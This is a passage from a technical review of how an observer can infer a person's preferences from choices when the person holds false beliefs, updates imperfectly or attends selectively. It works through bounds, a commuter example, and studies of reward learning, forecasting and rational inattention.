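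Because the bound is on the squared error, progress is slower than "proportional" suggests. Cutting the divergence to a hundredth of its size cuts the bound on the error itself only to a tenth. The constants can also be large. For false dynamics, Hong and colleagues show that

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − β)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the biggest total gap between the believed and assumed next-state probabilities for any one action. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier on Δ is 400. A gap of just 0.01 then allows a divergence of 4, nearly nine times the one that misled the commuter's observer by ten minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 40,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who look far ahead, though actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

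The errors were smaller in the experiments. Hong and colleagues built three simulated grids with a distant goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and some squares were lava. Simulated people who underestimated the risk of straying took dangerous routes to the goal, so an observer who assumed they knew the risk misjudged how much they valued the goal. This error grew steadily as the false belief got worse. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad using thrusters. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions, to represent better and worse models of the players. The closer the blend was to the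 imitation policy, the better the observer estimated where the player was trying to land.

In all of these tests the observer had only one number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. This matters because the two papers differ mainly in what they assume the observer knows about the reward beforehand. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Hong and colleagues assume a family of rewards in which exactly one member fits best and the fit curves away from it in every direction. In the driver's café example, adding 910 points and subtracting 1,000 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged under the observer's model, so the fit doesn't curve in that direction, c is zero, and the bound allows an infinite error. Offsetting changes like these could not arise in the tests, because they require more than one unknown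 number.

Skalse and Abate have other objections to the hopeful result. Two rewards can be a tiny squared distance apart and still rank everything in opposite orders. They also call strong log-concavity opaque, and note that Hong and colleagues do not say how often to expect it. Hong and colleagues found a simple case where the condition fails, a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. A choice breaks the condition if it becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again.

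Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on the application. An analyst who describes the reward with a few features that capture what the person cares about has some protection against modest errors about beliefs, but one who uses a neural network that can represent almost any reward has much less. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the proportional kind of bound to learning from human feedback when the state is partly hidden. Its bound on the error in the reward includes a term proportional to the error in beliefs about the hidden state, but those beliefs are the learning system's own estimates, so the result does not cover a person whose beliefs are false.

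### Options the person does not know about

The observer can also be wrong about which actions a person was choosing among. Suppose a new ferry crosses the commuter's river in 15 minutes, but she never hears of it. At 0.2 units a minute, the ferry is worth −3 to her, against −6 for the tunnel and −7 for the bridge as she imagines it. If she knew about the ferry, she would take it 94% of the time under softmax choice. The observer assumes she does know, and concludes from months without a ferry trip that she strongly dislikes ferries. The estimated dislike has no upper limit, because a stronger dislike always makes the record more likely. An assistant that acted on this estimate would keep her off the ferry for good, even though she only needed to be told about it.

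The same thing happens when the person knows about an option but can't use it. If the commuter drives a van that is too tall for the tunnel, she will always take the bridge, and an observer who doesn't know the van's height will infer that she dislikes tunnels. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that they can be catastrophic. Being unaware of an option has the same effect on behaviour as believing that it leads to nothing good, so we can treat it as an extreme false belief about the dynamics. An observer can easily miss that the person is unaware of an option, because the observer usually lists the actions before looking at any data.

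### Learning what someone believes from tasks with known goals

If an observer knew what the commuter wanted on some occasions, the observer could infer her beliefs from her choices on those occasions. Suppose she also delivers parcels across the river, for a fee that falls by 0.2 units a minute, and when delivering she cares only about the fee. The log-odds of her taking the tunnel are then −2 + 4q, where q is the probability she gives to a jam. If she takes the tunnel on 73.1% of deliveries, the log-odds are 1 and q is 0.75. Given this value of q, her choices when commuting imply that she has no taste for tunnels.

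Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for long sequences of decisions. It needs recordings of a person attempting several tasks whose rewards the observer knows, together with the true dynamics. It fits a separate set of action values Q for each task and a single model T of the dynamics the person believes in, which all the tasks share. The fit minimises

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

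The first sum runs over the recorded choices and is small when a softmax policy with these action values makes those choices likely. In the second, δ(s, a) is the Bellman error, the difference between Q(s, a) and the known reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the next states that T predicts. The constant ρ sets how heavily these errors count. Fitting T doesn't use the actual next states, because they show how the world works rather than what the person expected.

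Observing a single task is not enough to infer what a person believes about how the world works. Someone trying to reach a particular square might believe that every button leads straight there, and this belief would explain any behaviour. Observing several tasks with different targets rules it out, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues sometimes also assumed that people's mistakes come from mixing up real actions, such as thinking that "left" does what "down" actually does. This assumption improved the estimates when a simulated user confused the same buttons everywhere, but gave mixed results when the confusion varied from place to place.

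They tested the method on simulated users with known false beliefs. One user moved a point around a plane as if the arrow keys set its speed, although they actually set its acceleration, and so kept overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user believed inertia doesn't exist. On a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the user's reward, but it succeeded when given the beliefs the new method learned. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together from the same demonstrations did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

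Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known tasks. To infer how the players believed the game worked, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of its physics and looked for those that made the players' moves most sensible. The moves were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits the way players tended to hit the ground, as though they had underestimated gravity.

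The researchers used the estimate to help people play. When a player pressed a key, the software worked out where the player expected the lander to go and fired whichever thrusters would actually take it there. The software learned from earlier players' unassisted attempts. Each player had 45 attempts with help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

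The improvement is large for such a small study, but it is stronger evidence that the help was useful than that the players held the inferred beliefs. The assisted lander moved 30% more slowly on average, and a slower lander may be easier for anyone to fly. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts late would also seem to believe that the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the true dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to compute with. The estimate could not be checked because nobody knows what the players really believed. The researchers also inferred a reward function only from simulated players, not from the human ones.

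The method depends above all on knowing the person's goals in the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues write that it can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the person's actual beliefs are then usually too hard to find. They also assume that the beliefs stay fixed and carry over between tasks. In the tasks with continuous states, their models of the believed dynamics had at most seven parameters, and they expected larger models to need stronger restrictions.

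### Estimating wants and beliefs together

Tasks with known goals are often unavailable. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to learn a person's reward function and beliefs together from the person's ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the person works out what an ideal robot would do, given their wants and their idea of what the robot can do, and then rates the real robot by how closely it matches. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person's ideal policy gives to the robot's actions. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted rating is 43% of the highest possible rating.

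The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers choose in advance. The weights have a normal prior, and each set of next-state probabilities has a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The algorithm searches for the distribution over weights and beliefs that comes closest to the posterior given the ratings.

In a simulated test, a robot moved around a grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some simulated raters believed that the controls for up and down were swapped, and others had all four directions mixed up. Gong and Zhang compared their full method with a version that assumes correct beliefs, with standard maximum entropy IRL, and with an adapted version of the joint-estimation method that Reddy and colleagues had also used for comparison. Smaller errors are better:

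| Method | Reward error, up and down swapped | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, up and down swapped | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's full method | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Earlier joint method, adapted | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

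With up and down swapped, the methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true reward. A rater who wants the robot to go up, and thinks the "down" command takes it there, gives high ratings to "down" commands. An observer who assumes the rater knows what the commands do then concludes that the rater wants the robot at the bottom.

Gong and Zhang then recruited 20 people online for each of two robots, one humanoid and one wheeled, and kept 12 valid responses for each. The robot's job was to fetch coffee, and in the rain it could carry an umbrella, at some risk of spilling the coffee. Before watching any demonstrations, people shown the humanoid thought a spill more likely than those shown the wheeled robot did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). In the simulation, the humanoid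 was actually less likely to spill. From the ratings of seven demonstrations, the full method correctly inferred that people minded more about the humanoid getting wet. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the reverse, probably because it assumed raters knew how safe the umbrella was in the simulation, so their lack of enthusiasm for it suggested that they didn't mind the robot getting wet.

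This is a rare case in which ignoring a false belief reversed an inferred preference in real people, but the result comes from only 24 responses, with p-values close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The belief was also false only because the researchers chose the spill rates, which participants had no way of knowing when they answered the question about spills.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the theorem assumes that the process by which wants and beliefs produce a rating is unknown, and they fix that process. They are right that it doesn't apply. But as they also acknowledge, learning the beliefs makes an already ambiguous problem more ambiguous, and many combinations of wants and beliefs may still explain the same ratings. Their priors and choice of features partly determine which combination the method selects.

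Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior that says people's beliefs are probably about right. Their data are recordings of an expert's states, actions and next states, with no access to the real environment. The method looks for the reward and the believed dynamics P̂ that maximise the average over the recordings of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

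where π is the softmax policy for that reward and those beliefs. The first term asks how well they explain what the expert did, and the second asks how well the beliefs predict what happened next. The number λ represents the observer's confidence in the expert. A very large λ brings back rational expectations. With λ at zero, nothing in the data separates a high reward from an expectation of good things to follow. Wei and colleagues say that their prior relieves this ambiguity "to some extent".

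Every row of the commuter's table explains her choices equally well, so the first term is the same for all of them. The second term is largest when the believed chance of a jam equals the actual frequency, 0.25. For any λ above zero, the method therefore selects the row with correct beliefs and a taste for tunnels, which is the wrong row if she actually thinks the bridge jams on three mornings in four. The method can detect a false belief only when correct beliefs would make the person's choices harder to explain.

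Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in a different benefit. With a large λ, the believed dynamics must match the recordings, but outside the recorded situations the algorithm is free to make them as unfavourable as possible to the policy it is learning. This discourages the policy from relying on untested predictions. In MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks, their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods for learning from fixed recordings. They also proved that the gap between the learner's and the expert's performance is at most

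ε_π / (1 − β) + β (C + 1) R_max √(2ε_P) / (1 − β)²

where ε_π is the error in predicting the expert's actions, ε_P is the error in the dynamics, and C limits how far the learner strays from situations the expert visited. At a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplies the first error by 10 and the term with the square root by at least 90 times the maximum reward. The learned dynamics therefore have to be very accurate for the bound to be useful. A good score in these tests shows that the learned policy works well, which is not the same as recovering a false belief that someone actually held.

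### Learning the bias, or knowing it in advance

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole process by which people turn wants into actions, instead of assuming that only their beliefs were wrong. They represented this process with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. They used simulated demonstrators, some optimal and some with various biases, with and without random noise. To test the inferred reward, they gave it to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained. They also moved the walls in the grid and tested whether the learned process, combined with the inferred reward, could predict the demonstrator's moves.

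According to Hong and colleagues, it is difficult to learn biases in this way without prior knowledge of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this. A network flexible enough to represent any bias can also represent the planner that ignores the reward, so avoiding such explanations requires something other than the demonstrations.

In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated a range of biases as changes to the Bellman equation. According to Skalse and Abate, they found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate can reduce them. Chan et al. also found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes learn more about the person's reward than if the person behaved optimally.

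A false belief can make a person's behaviour reveal how strongly she prefers one option to another, but only to an observer who knows about the belief. Suppose a diner can eat at a nearby café or walk further to a restaurant that is always open, and doesn't mind the walk. If she knows the restaurant is always open, she will go there from any distance as long as she likes it better than the café, so her choice reveals which she prefers but not by how much. Another diner, who doesn't mind the walk either, wrongly believes that with every extra block there is a 20% chance that the restaurant will close before she arrives, leaving her with nothing to eat. She is willing to walk two extra blocks but not three. She thinks her chance of a meal is 64% after two blocks and 51.2% after three, so the restaurant must be worth between 1.56 and 1.95 times as much to her as the café. An observer who assumes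 that she knows the opening hours will wrongly conclude that she dislikes walking.

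## When people revise their beliefs as evidence arrives

People often correct their beliefs as they see more, so their beliefs may change between one action and the next. For example, a diner who thinks a restaurant might be closed finds out when she gets there. To infer what she wants, an observer has to work out what she believed at the start, what she has seen since, and how she revised her beliefs in response.

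### Planning with a belief state

When a person sees only part of the world, the usual model has her plan from a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to each state s that the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state s′ before the observation. P(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if action a led to state s′, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. All of these probabilities are the person's own, so she can apply the rule perfectly and still be wrong because she started from a bad guess, misunderstands the dynamics, or trusts a source she shouldn't.

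At seven o'clock the commuter thinks the bridge is equally likely to be jammed or clear. She expects that over the next ten minutes a jam has a 20% chance of clearing and a clear bridge has a 10% chance of jamming, so she puts the chance of a jam at ten past seven at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. Then the radio, which she thinks is right 70% of the time, reports a jam. The probability of a true report of a jam is 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315, and the probability of a false one is 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. She now believes the chance of a jam is 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.165), or about 66%.

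Decision problems of this kind are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. They have a Bellman equation with b in place of s:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a) + β Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

The second sum is over the observations she might make, and b′ is her belief after making each one. Because the equation accounts for her future beliefs, an action can be worth taking purely for what she will learn from it.

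Suppose a side road leads up a hill from which the commuter can see the bridge before choosing a route. For simplicity, assume she has no preference for or against tunnels in themselves and makes no mistakes in choosing. The tunnel is worth −6 to her, a clear bridge −4 and a jammed bridge −8. If she thinks a jam is 50% likely, her best expected value without looking is −6. If she looks, she takes the bridge when it is clear and the tunnel when it isn't, which averages −5. Looking is therefore worth one unit, or five minutes of driving. If she thought a jam was only 10% likely, it would be worth one minute. So if she makes a four-minute detour to the hill, an observer can infer that she puts the chance of a jam between 40% and 60%. An observer who assumes she already knows the traffic will wrongly attribute the detour to a liking for hills.

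### Reading wants and beliefs from a walk

*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer each other's beliefs and preferences from their actions. In its best-known scene, a student looks for lunch on a campus with parking places for two food trucks. Three trucks might park there, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near place, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude from his route that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't there, and that he likes Korean food better than Lebanese.

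The model reaches the same conclusion by treating the student as a POMDP planner. It computes how likely he would be to take that walk under each combination of tastes and starting beliefs, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination given the walk. Volunteers watched many such scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. Their average ratings correlated above 0.9 with the model's, for both tastes and beliefs. A version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are did much worse, as one would expect, since a student who knew that would have no good reason to look round the building.

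*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added another human failing, temptation. Its simulated people discount a reward that is d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 today and the second $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches to the $100. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this switch, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

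The simulated person walks around a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one episode she takes a long route to the café, past the noodle shop, when a shorter route would have led past a doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, her path has at least two sensible explanations. She may have known that she would give in to the doughnuts, and gone round to avoid them. Or she may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café. We therefore can't infer her preferences separately from her beliefs. A strong liking for noodles best explains her path if she was confident that the shop was open, but if she thought it was closed, we can't tell from the path whether she likes noodles.

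Like Ramachandran and Amir, Evans and colleagues compute a posterior distribution, but besides the person's utilities, theirs covers her starting beliefs, whether she is naive or sophisticated (or doesn't discount at all), how strongly she discounts and how noisy her choices are. They have to supply the map, the opening hours, the discounting formula and a range for each unknown, and they treat every value in that range as equally likely at first.

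They tested the program against human judges. In one experiment, they told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips on which she had gone to the café. These judges rated explanations that involved temptation highest. In another experiment, 71 people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's explanations followed the same pattern. Temptation explains the walker's behaviour only for a narrow range of utilities. If she sets out for the café but gives in to doughnuts on the way, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not so much more that she could have walked past them.

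In the last test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way round to the café on one. Counting choices suggests that she prefers doughnuts. The model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges said she does. The two figures are close but measure different things. The judges' figure also has a margin of error of 7 points, so a larger group could be evenly split.

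A more basic limit of the evidence in both papers is that the walkers were drawings or simulations, so the human judges couldn't be right or wrong about what the walkers wanted. Agreement with the judges shows only that a model captures how people attribute wants and beliefs. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

### Inverse rational control

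Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes from one moment to the next so that they can look for those beliefs in its brain. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed a method for inferring these beliefs. They assume that the animal chooses the best actions given its beliefs, but that its beliefs about how its world works may be wrong. They point out that the hidden facts in Baker and colleagues' work stayed fixed until the agent saw them, whereas in their own work the hidden facts keep changing and the agent never sees them clearly.

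The test case is a simulated forager with two feeding boxes. Food appears in the boxes and disappears again at random, and each box displays one of five colours as a hint about whether food is inside. Pressing a button to open a box subtracts 0.3 of the value of a food reward from the forager's total, each step of travel subtracts 0.2, and resting in the middle adds 0.2. After the forager opens a box, it knows that no food is left there, so its estimate of the probability that the box contains food drops to zero, then climbs at a rate that depends on how often it thinks food appears. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step, but the forager believes the probability is 0.20.

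The experimenter sees the forager's actions and everything the forager sees, but not its beliefs, its costs or the rates it assumes. The fitting procedure uses the current guess at the unknown numbers to work out what the forager probably believed at each moment, then adjusts the numbers to make the forager's actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeats. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values, and the reconstructed beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second forager with the estimated numbers. It chose actions about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited similar times between button presses.

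That last comparison is weak evidence that the inferred beliefs are right, since five sets of beliefs in the commuter's table produced identical behaviour. The same trade-off occurs in the fitted model, where an optimistic view of how often food appears goes together with a higher penalty for pressing the button, and the two have opposite effects on how often the forager opens a box. The direct comparison with the true numbers is better evidence, but the forager in that comparison belonged to the same family of models that Wu and colleagues were fitting.

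Experimenters rarely know exactly what an animal perceives, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) removes the requirement that they do. In its task, a "firefly" blinks somewhere on a plain, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. No landmarks are visible, so the animal must use the movement of the ground's texture to judge how far it has gone, and this judgement contains noise internal to its nervous system. The method therefore generates many possible streams of perceptions (50 in the paper's tests) and looks for the internal model that makes the animal's steering most probable on average across them.

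Doing this for every candidate model would normally require solving a hard planning problem each time. Kwon and colleagues instead train a single neural network on randomly chosen versions of the task, with the numbers that define each version as part of its input. The trained network can then supply a near-optimal policy for any mistaken view of the task within this family of versions. From data on steering towards 500 fireflies, the method accurately recovered the internal models of simulated agents, the only kind tested in the paper. The experimenter still has to know how the virtual world works and what form the agent's mistakes can take.

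In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, the same group moved beyond agents they had designed to fit the theory. Pitkow describes how they trained an artificial neural network to forage without building belief states into it, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found the properties of its activity that implemented those beliefs. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* sets out a related method for experiments in which people follow a target with a computer mouse. The method estimates how clearly they see the target, how much they mind moving, and how their idea of the task differs from the real one.

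### When people don't follow Bayes' rule

All of these models allow people to start from false beliefs but assume that they update correctly. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a jam after a traffic report are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if there really is a jam. To describe people who weigh evidence differently, economists raise each factor to a power:

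posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b

Setting a and b to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Someone with a below 1 underreacts to evidence, and someone with a above 1 overreacts. If b is below 1, the person neglects what she knew before. (Confirmation bias needs a further change, in which a depends on whether the evidence agrees with what the person already thinks.)

Suppose the commuter starts from even odds and hears two independent reports of a jam, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Under Bayes' rule the odds become 49/9, a probability of 84.5%. With a = 0.5 they become 7/3, or 70%, as if she had heard only one report. Now suppose she starts at 25% and hears one report. Under Bayes' rule she reaches 44%, but with a = 1 and b = 0.5 she reaches 57%. If she uses these values at every update, each new report reduces the weight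 of everything before it.

These errors can make an observer misjudge how much a person cares about something. Suppose the commuter hears two reports every morning, has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and has no taste for tunnels. When both reports say the bridge is jammed, she puts the chance of a jam at 70%, and her log-odds of taking the tunnel are 0.8. When both say it is clear, she puts the chance at 30%, and the log-odds are −0.8. An observer who assumes Bayes' rule thinks her beliefs swing between 84.5% and 15.5%, so her behaviour seems to change too little. This observer would correctly infer that she has no taste for tunnels, but would estimate that she minds each minute of travel by 0.116 units instead of 0.2, a little more than half the true value. An observer who already knew how much she minds each minute could use the same data to infer a instead.

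*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) builds imperfect belief updating into a general framework. An analyst fixes some parts of the decision model, such as the person's goal, and estimates others, which can include how far the person's updating departs from Bayes' rule. Using simulated medical diagnosis, the paper shows how differently agents' beliefs can move after the same three consecutive positive results. Rawat and Rust cite laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025) in which human subjects decided badly because their beliefs differed from those that Bayes' rule implies.

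### What forecasters do with news

Professional forecasters state their beliefs and revise them at regular intervals, so economists can study how they update without having to infer what they want. The standard test compares two numbers. The revision is the new forecast minus the old forecast of the same thing. The error is the eventual outcome minus the new forecast. Economists then fit

error = c + d · revision

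If forecasters use news correctly, their revisions shouldn't predict their errors, and d is zero. A positive d means that they tend to revise too little, and a negative d means that they tend to revise too much.

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) applied this regression to averages across forecasters. For US inflation over the coming year, d was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to come in 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the average forecast underreacted, moving only about 45% of the way. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) ran the same regression on individual forecasters for many economic and financial variables. For most of the variables, though not short-term interest rates, d was negative, which means the typical forecaster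 overreacted.

A small model produces both results, even though they seem contradictory. Suppose inflation is going to be x points higher than everyone expected. Each forecaster sees x plus some private noise, and moves her forecast by a fraction K of what she sees. In the average forecast the noise cancels, so the revision is Kx and the remaining error is (1 − K)x. The slope d is then (1 − K)/K, which is positive whenever K is below 1. For an individual the noise doesn't cancel. If G is the fraction that Bayes' rule recommends, the slope for individuals is G/K − 1, which is zero for a Bayesian and negative for anyone who moves too far. With G = 0.5 and K = 0.7, the slope is 0.43 for the average and −0.29 for individuals.

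The average forecast moves too little because forecasters can't see each other's information, and someone who could see all of it would rightly revise by the full amount. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's result is therefore compatible with every forecaster being a perfect Bayesian, but the results for individual forecasters are not. Bordalo and colleagues explain the individual results with "diagnostic expectations", in which people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. An observer inferring one person's reward from her choices needs the individual figure, because that person acts on her own belief, not the average belief.

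Individual slopes are, however, sensitive to reporting mistakes. If a forecaster rounds carelessly or makes a typing error that puts her forecast too high, her revision goes up and her error goes down by the same amount. This pushes d below zero even if she handles news perfectly.

Newer studies suggest that a has no single value. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2021), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that average forecasts respond too little when a shock hits but overshoot later. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, had people forecast random series in an experiment, and found that they overreacted more when the series was less persistent, meaning that recent values were less useful for predicting later ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise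 their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. For the same person, a might therefore be above 1 for a vague rumour about the bridge and below 1 for a live picture of it. An analyst has little reason to expect a value taken from a survey of inflation forecasts to hold for commuters.

### When paying attention is costly

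People also choose how much evidence to take in. In theories of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, a person decides how closely to look at her options and weighs better decisions against the effort of looking. The most common measure of effort is the amount by which she expects looking to reduce the entropy of her beliefs, multiplied by a cost λ per unit. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that her choices then follow a modified softmax rule:

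P(j | v) = w_j exp(v_j / λ) / Σ w_l exp(v_l / λ)

Here v_j is what option j is really worth on this occasion, and w_j is how often she expects to choose it overall, given what she believed before looking. An option she thinks is usually bad gets a low weight, or even zero. If the weight is zero, she never chooses that option.

An observer could mistake these weights for tastes. Suppose the commuter has λ = 1 and no taste for tunnels, and believes before looking that the bridge is jammed on 75% of mornings. Her weight on the tunnel is then 0.83, and she takes it on 97% of jammed mornings and 39% of clear ones. Someone who always knows the traffic, chooses by ordinary softmax, and likes tunnels enough to drive nearly eight extra minutes for one would take the tunnel at exactly the same rates.

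Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask when data can separate these explanations. They suppose that the person knows part of what each option is worth, such as its price, and is uncertain about the rest. Changes in the known part help separate the explanations. For example, under ordinary softmax choice, a toll that makes the tunnel worse by one unit lowers the log-odds of taking it by one. For the inattentive commuter, the same toll lowers them by nearly two, because she also gives the tunnel less weight before she looks, and the size of this extra effect depends on her beliefs.

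The strongest results in the paper require the analyst to know that people's prior beliefs are correct. Without that knowledge, the analyst can still identify the parts of payoffs and information costs that depend on observed characteristics, if those characteristics vary enough. The same variation also identifies the prior, provided that people with the same observed characteristics don't differ in hidden ways. In most real data they do, and the analyst can then identify the prior only by assuming that it is fairly close to the truth. The results also depend on using entropy to measure information costs and on restricting which characteristics affect which part of the model.

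*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies rational inattention to data on about 140,000 videos. It treats the users who comment on a group of videos as a single agent. The state of the world is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The agent's action combines the number of comments the video had after two days with whether its ratings were positive, neutral or negative.

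Hoiles and colleagues first ask whether any utility function could explain the data. If so, the agent's choices must pass two tests:

- Given what the agent knew when it chose an action, no other action would have had higher expected utility.
- Swapping ways of paying attention between different groups of videos would not raise total utility. (The same ways of paying attention are in use before and after the swap, so their costs cancel and the analyst doesn't need to know them.)

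Hoiles and colleagues sorted the videos by category and compared the categories in pairs. Ten of YouTube's 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed. Only two passed with the entropy measure of cost. They conclude that most groups of users are rationally inattentive and prefer to comment on popular videos, and report that the fitted utilities predict commenting with 83% accuracy.

I find the result about preferences hard to accept. A video with more viewers will collect more comments even if no viewer cares how popular it is, and in the model this counts as a preference of the group. The categories that passed did so by a small margin, on average less than 1% of the size of the utilities, though those that failed did so by even less. Hoiles and colleagues also had to specify what users believed before they looked. They set this prior equal to the actual share of popular videos,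 which is the rational expectations assumption again, applied to beliefs before looking instead of after.

### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that the person knows her own reward function. But someone who has just joined a film service may not know whether she likes thrillers until she has watched a few. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees which films such a person picks but not how much she enjoys them. What the observer can learn about her preferences depends on how she learns them herself.

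She may be a "no-regret" learner. Her shortfall is how much more enjoyment she would have had in total by watching the best kind of film every evening, and she is no-regret if the average shortfall per evening shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do well by assuming that she likes best whatever she chose last. The total loss from acting on this guess is at most one unit more than her own shortfall. When the problem has many states, the observer remembers her last choice in each of them, and the extra loss is at most one unit for each state.

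But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers behaves the same way whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the rewards of a no-regret learner, there is some learner for whom the errors never shrink to zero. A service that ran out of thrillers couldn't work out from her behaviour what to offer her instead.

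The observer can do better if the viewer keeps choosing by a softmax rule and her estimates of her own enjoyment gradually become correct. The observer finds the rewards whose softmax probabilities match the shares of films she has watched so far. Suppose she enjoys thrillers one unit more than comedies, but chooses evenly between them for her first 20 evenings before she realises this. From then on she chooses thrillers 73% of the time. The estimated difference is about 0.78 after 100 evenings and about 0.98 after 1,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, and a similar one for problems with many states, which gives less weight to errors in states that she rarely visits.

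This requires the observer to know how noisy her choices are and to fix the total of the rewards, since choices reveal only differences between rewards. Above all, the proof requires her estimates to approach the truth quickly enough, and real viewers' estimates may not. Someone who sees two bad comedies in her first week may never try another, and so never learn that she would have liked most of them. Every further evening without a comedy will then make the observer more confident that she dislikes them, as with the commuter who hasn't heard of the ferry.

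## Assumptions and data that can separate beliefs from preferences

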